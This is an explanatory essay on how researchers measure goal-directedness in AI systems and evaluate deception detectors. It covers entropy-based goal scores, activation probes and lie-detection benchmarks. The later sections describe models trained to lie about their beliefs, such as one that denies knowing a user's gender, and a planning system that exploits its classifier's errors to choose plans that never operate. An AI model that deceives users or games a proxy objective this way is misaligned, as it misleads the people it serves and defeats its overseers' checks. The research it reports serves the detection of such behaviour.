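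In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The method doesn't assume that a mouse that wants cheese always gets it. For each possible success rate, it makes the most random prediction with that success rate, then keeps the prediction that best fits the mouse. Here that prediction gives "toward the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is:

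0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to mice that do worse than chance would fix this.

If nobody knows the goal, the method scores many possible goals and picks the one with the highest score. In one experiment, researchers calculated the best policies for reaching a target area in a small grid, with the area between one and four squares long. The real goal's score fell as the area grew, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so a goal of reaching only those squares kept a high score. The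 method gave a higher score to this narrower goal than to the real one, which the researchers knew because they had used it to calculate the policy.

The method also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Any agent that never acts at random also gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes, and suggest that looking inside networks might eventually work better.

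### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's weights or from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use one to estimate a ratio. It compares how likely we would be to get a policy π by choosing a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with how likely we would be to get π by choosing a policy at random:

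G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The ratio is hard to calculate directly, so they train a classifier to predict which process produced a policy. If both processes are equally common and the classifier assigns an 80 percent probability that a policy came from a random reward, then G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

For language models, Xu and Rivera used limited feedback as a substitute for sparse rewards. An agent that gets rewards in only a few situations has to plan ahead, so they fine-tuned some copies of Llama 2 on feedback about one random word or word fragment per example, and others on feedback about every word or fragment. A probe learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their activations. It still worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, and it placed copies that got feedback on ten fragments between the two kinds. The probe evidently detects something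 about how the models were trained. Whether it detects goal-directedness depends on how closely limited feedback resembles sparse rewards, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no agreed ground truth to check it against.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines the two approaches. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each. It made more mistakes in grids that were bigger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

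They also tried grids containing a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its bad moves were toward the key. From its behavior alone, we might conclude that getting keys was part of its goal. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The best probe correctly identified what was in about 70 percent of the squares and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. The researchers treated the reconstructed map as the model's beliefs. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one.

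This is a promising approach to Kripke's problem of error. If a probe shows that the model represented the goal square in the wrong place, that is evidence that a bad move was a failed attempt to reach the square.

The evidence is still weak. An inaccurate map will make some bad moves look right by luck. The model's moves were optimal about 87 percent of the time on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the reconstructed one. The researchers think this is partly because they reduced a blurry map to a single position for the goal. Editing the activations their probes read, one layer at a time, didn't change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found.

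### This cheese or any cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that either approach can find a system's goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively".

One of their reasons is granularity. However precisely we describe a goal, we can add another condition and ask whether that was part of the goal too. For example, we can ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now, claim it for later, or only stop being hungry.

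Many of these questions have answers that we can find by experiment. We can swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still goes for it, or offer it cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. But there may be no answer to whether the mouse wants cheese or something that looks, smells, tastes and nourishes exactly like cheese. No swap would help us decide, and the answer would make no difference to what the mouse does. The granularity problem therefore includes some questions for which we lack evidence and perhaps some for which there is no fact to find, and Rajcic and Søgaard's argument doesn't distinguish the two.

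Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score like 0.19 depends on which goal and which outcomes the researchers choose to consider. But anyone who does the calculation with the same goal and outcomes will get 0.19. Speed also depends on what we measure it against, and we can still enforce speed limits. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, though they would rather study how goal-directed behavior develops in simulations.

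### A thousand networks and a failed probe

Rajcic and Søgaard also report an experiment, which they take to show that networks don't directly encode goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters were in different places. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because a network can achieve the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

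A made-up example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that each network has three weights and takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂:

output = v × (w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂)

In task A, the network should output x₁, and in task B it should output x₂. These four networks all do their tasks perfectly:

| Task | w₁ | w₂ | v | v × w₁ | v × w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
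| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe multiplies each weight by a fixed number, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the network as A if the total is positive. The two A networks have opposite weights, so their totals average out to the constant. The same is true of the two B networks. The constant would have to be positive to classify both A networks correctly and negative to classify both B networks correctly, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly. But we can easily tell the networks apart by multiplying v by the other two weights, or by running each network on x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the A networks output 1 and the B networks output 0.

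A nonlinear probe could learn to do this multiplication, but larger networks are harder to handle. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) points out that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a training set of 1,000 networks will include very few of them. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) reports that classifiers built to ignore the order were better than ordinary ones at identifying which image a small network encoded, even when the ordinary ones had also trained on reordered copies.

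Running the networks avoids the problem. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that have the same design and q weights, and whose calculations are analytic, meaning smooth in a particular mathematical sense. It proves that almost any 2q + 1 test inputs are enough to tell apart every pair of these networks that compute different functions. Linear networks meet the smoothness condition. Many modern networks don't, because they use a component called ReLU, whose output has a sharp corner. Two such networks can match on every test input and still differ between those inputs. In an experiment, a classifier that examined small networks' responses to test inputs correctly identified the handwritten digit each network encoded 98.6 percent of the time.

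So unless the same dividing line happened to solve both of Rajcic and Søgaard's tasks, there was a fact about which task each network could do, and running the network on a few points would have revealed it. Networks that work very differently inside can still clearly do the same task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' inductive bias might explain the failure, and they say elsewhere in the paper that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

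None of this solves the granularity problem for goals that lead to the same behavior on every input.

### A hospital that never operates

Even a probe that correctly identified an objective inside a system could mislead us about what the system will do. Belrose and Pope give an example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, while arguing that talk of goals only summarizes behavior. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate.

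The inner objective is explicit in the code. But if N is small, the system chooses the safest-looking of a few ordinary plans, so its behavior depends mostly on the language model. If N is huge, it will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the model's plans is an endless cleaning plan, and that the classifier always gives it the lowest estimate. The system chooses such a plan about 0.1 percent of the time with N = 10 and more than 99.99 percent of the time with N = 100,000. A probe would find the same objective in both versions of the system.

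Belrose and Pope add that a larger N wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital or hack its own server. They think the classifier would have learned simple features of past plans, and that blackmail and hacking aren't the best way to produce those features. Researchers could test this prediction about classifiers.

Someone could object that the version with a huge N pursues its inner objective relentlessly, but that this objective was always a low estimate and "avoid lawsuits" was only the developers' name for it. We could argue about which of these is the system's real goal, as we could about the CoinRun agent whose actor and critic were inconsistent. The hospital can work out which plans the system will choose without settling that argument.

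### Was that a lie?

Researchers need examples of lies and honest statements to test a deception detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that good examples don't yet exist. They want to detect strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, researchers need to know what the AI believed and wanted.

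A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, but an opossum that plays dead is only following an instinct. We can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, we are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs.

In MASK, an honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach. When the president asked about the breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro said that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and expressionless face, as if it were writing a novel. It is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone or just writing fiction.

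Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to produce better examples. They define a lie more simply, as a false statement the speaker believes to be false. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may believe it, or may say it by reflex.

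They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. One model believes the user is female. When it translates "I was very pleased" into French for the user, it chooses the feminine form. When the user asks about their gender directly, it reasons that it should deny knowing, then says it has no information about it.

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest statements. The detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the newly trained models, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had deliberately chosen models whose reasoning revealed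 their beliefs.

Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases that some method can detect. This leaves a serious shortage of evidence, but it is no reason to think the models lack definite beliefs in the other cases.

In a footnote, Smith and colleagues suggest that there may also be cases where there is no fact about exactly what someone believes. Suppose you get to work and realize you left your keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether you believe that it is on the bed, that it is somewhere in the bedroom, or that it is in a coat pocket.

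Such ambiguity often doesn't matter. If you tell a colleague that the card is in your bag, you are lying whichever of these beliefs you have, because each implies that the card is at home. Similarly, we may not be able to say exactly what the French translator believes about the user's gender, but on any plausible answer it has some information.

The label is harder to choose when the statement is true according to some of the possible beliefs and false according to others. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini then called itself Qwen, and it was very difficult to make it stop, but with the MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying almost always worked. Smith and colleagues therefore think the instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. If Gemini still believed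 it was Gemini, the statement was a lie, and if Gemini was playing a part, the statement might be neither.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 clear lies, 100 clear truths and 100 of these statements about being Qwen. A detector flags all the clear lies and nothing else. If we label the Qwen statements honest, the detector's balanced accuracy is 100 percent. If we label them lies, it has caught half of the lies, and its balanced accuracy falls to 75 percent.

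### Looking harder or changing the question

If the researchers just don't know what Gemini believes, they should look for more evidence. They could reword the instructions, or give Gemini a task where knowing which model it really is would help. Smith and colleagues recommend studying systems that take actions, because what a system does can contradict what it says, and they don't think the difficulties are insurmountable. With enough evidence, the researchers could label the Qwen statements and find out whether the detector's correct score is 75 or 100 percent.

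If there is no fact about what Gemini believes, more evidence won't produce the right label, and the researchers should stop trying to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, deal with a similar problem, in which people rate whether a text is toxic and more than one answer may be reasonable. They recommend letting raters select every reasonable answer instead of forcing them to pick one. They also separate careless mistakes from answers that a rater would stand by on reflection. When they compared five language models as judges of toxicity, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one their method selected.

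*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) proposes reporting a range instead of a single score. The detector's range would be 75 to 100 percent. Researchers who measure goals could similarly report a mouse's scores for both "this cheese" and "any cheese", without choosing one as its real goal.

Researchers usually won't know whether they lack evidence about what a model believes or whether there is no fact to find. If they treat a missing fact as missing evidence, they will waste some time on experiments. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because they might excuse a real lie as a borderline case. They therefore have reason to keep testing as long as the beliefs the model might hold would lead it to behave differently.

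Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several. A detector can be useful in this way if it picks up something that tends to go with bad behavior, whether or not the model has definite beliefs. The strong hope is that developers will be able to say, for example, that there is at least a 95 percent chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. That requires a fact about the model's beliefs, but not a very precise one. A developer checking whether a model believes it is trying to escape human control doesn't need the kind of detail that is missing in the keycard example.

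Labels matter more if developers also use the detector in training, which Smith and colleagues mention as a way to reduce deception. If developers penalize "I am Qwen" as a lie, they will push the model to reject names that its instructions give it. When there is no fact about what the current model believes, they have to base the label on how they want the next model to behave. A company that sells its assistant to other businesses to rebrand might want it to accept a new name but still admit which model it is when a user sincerely asks.
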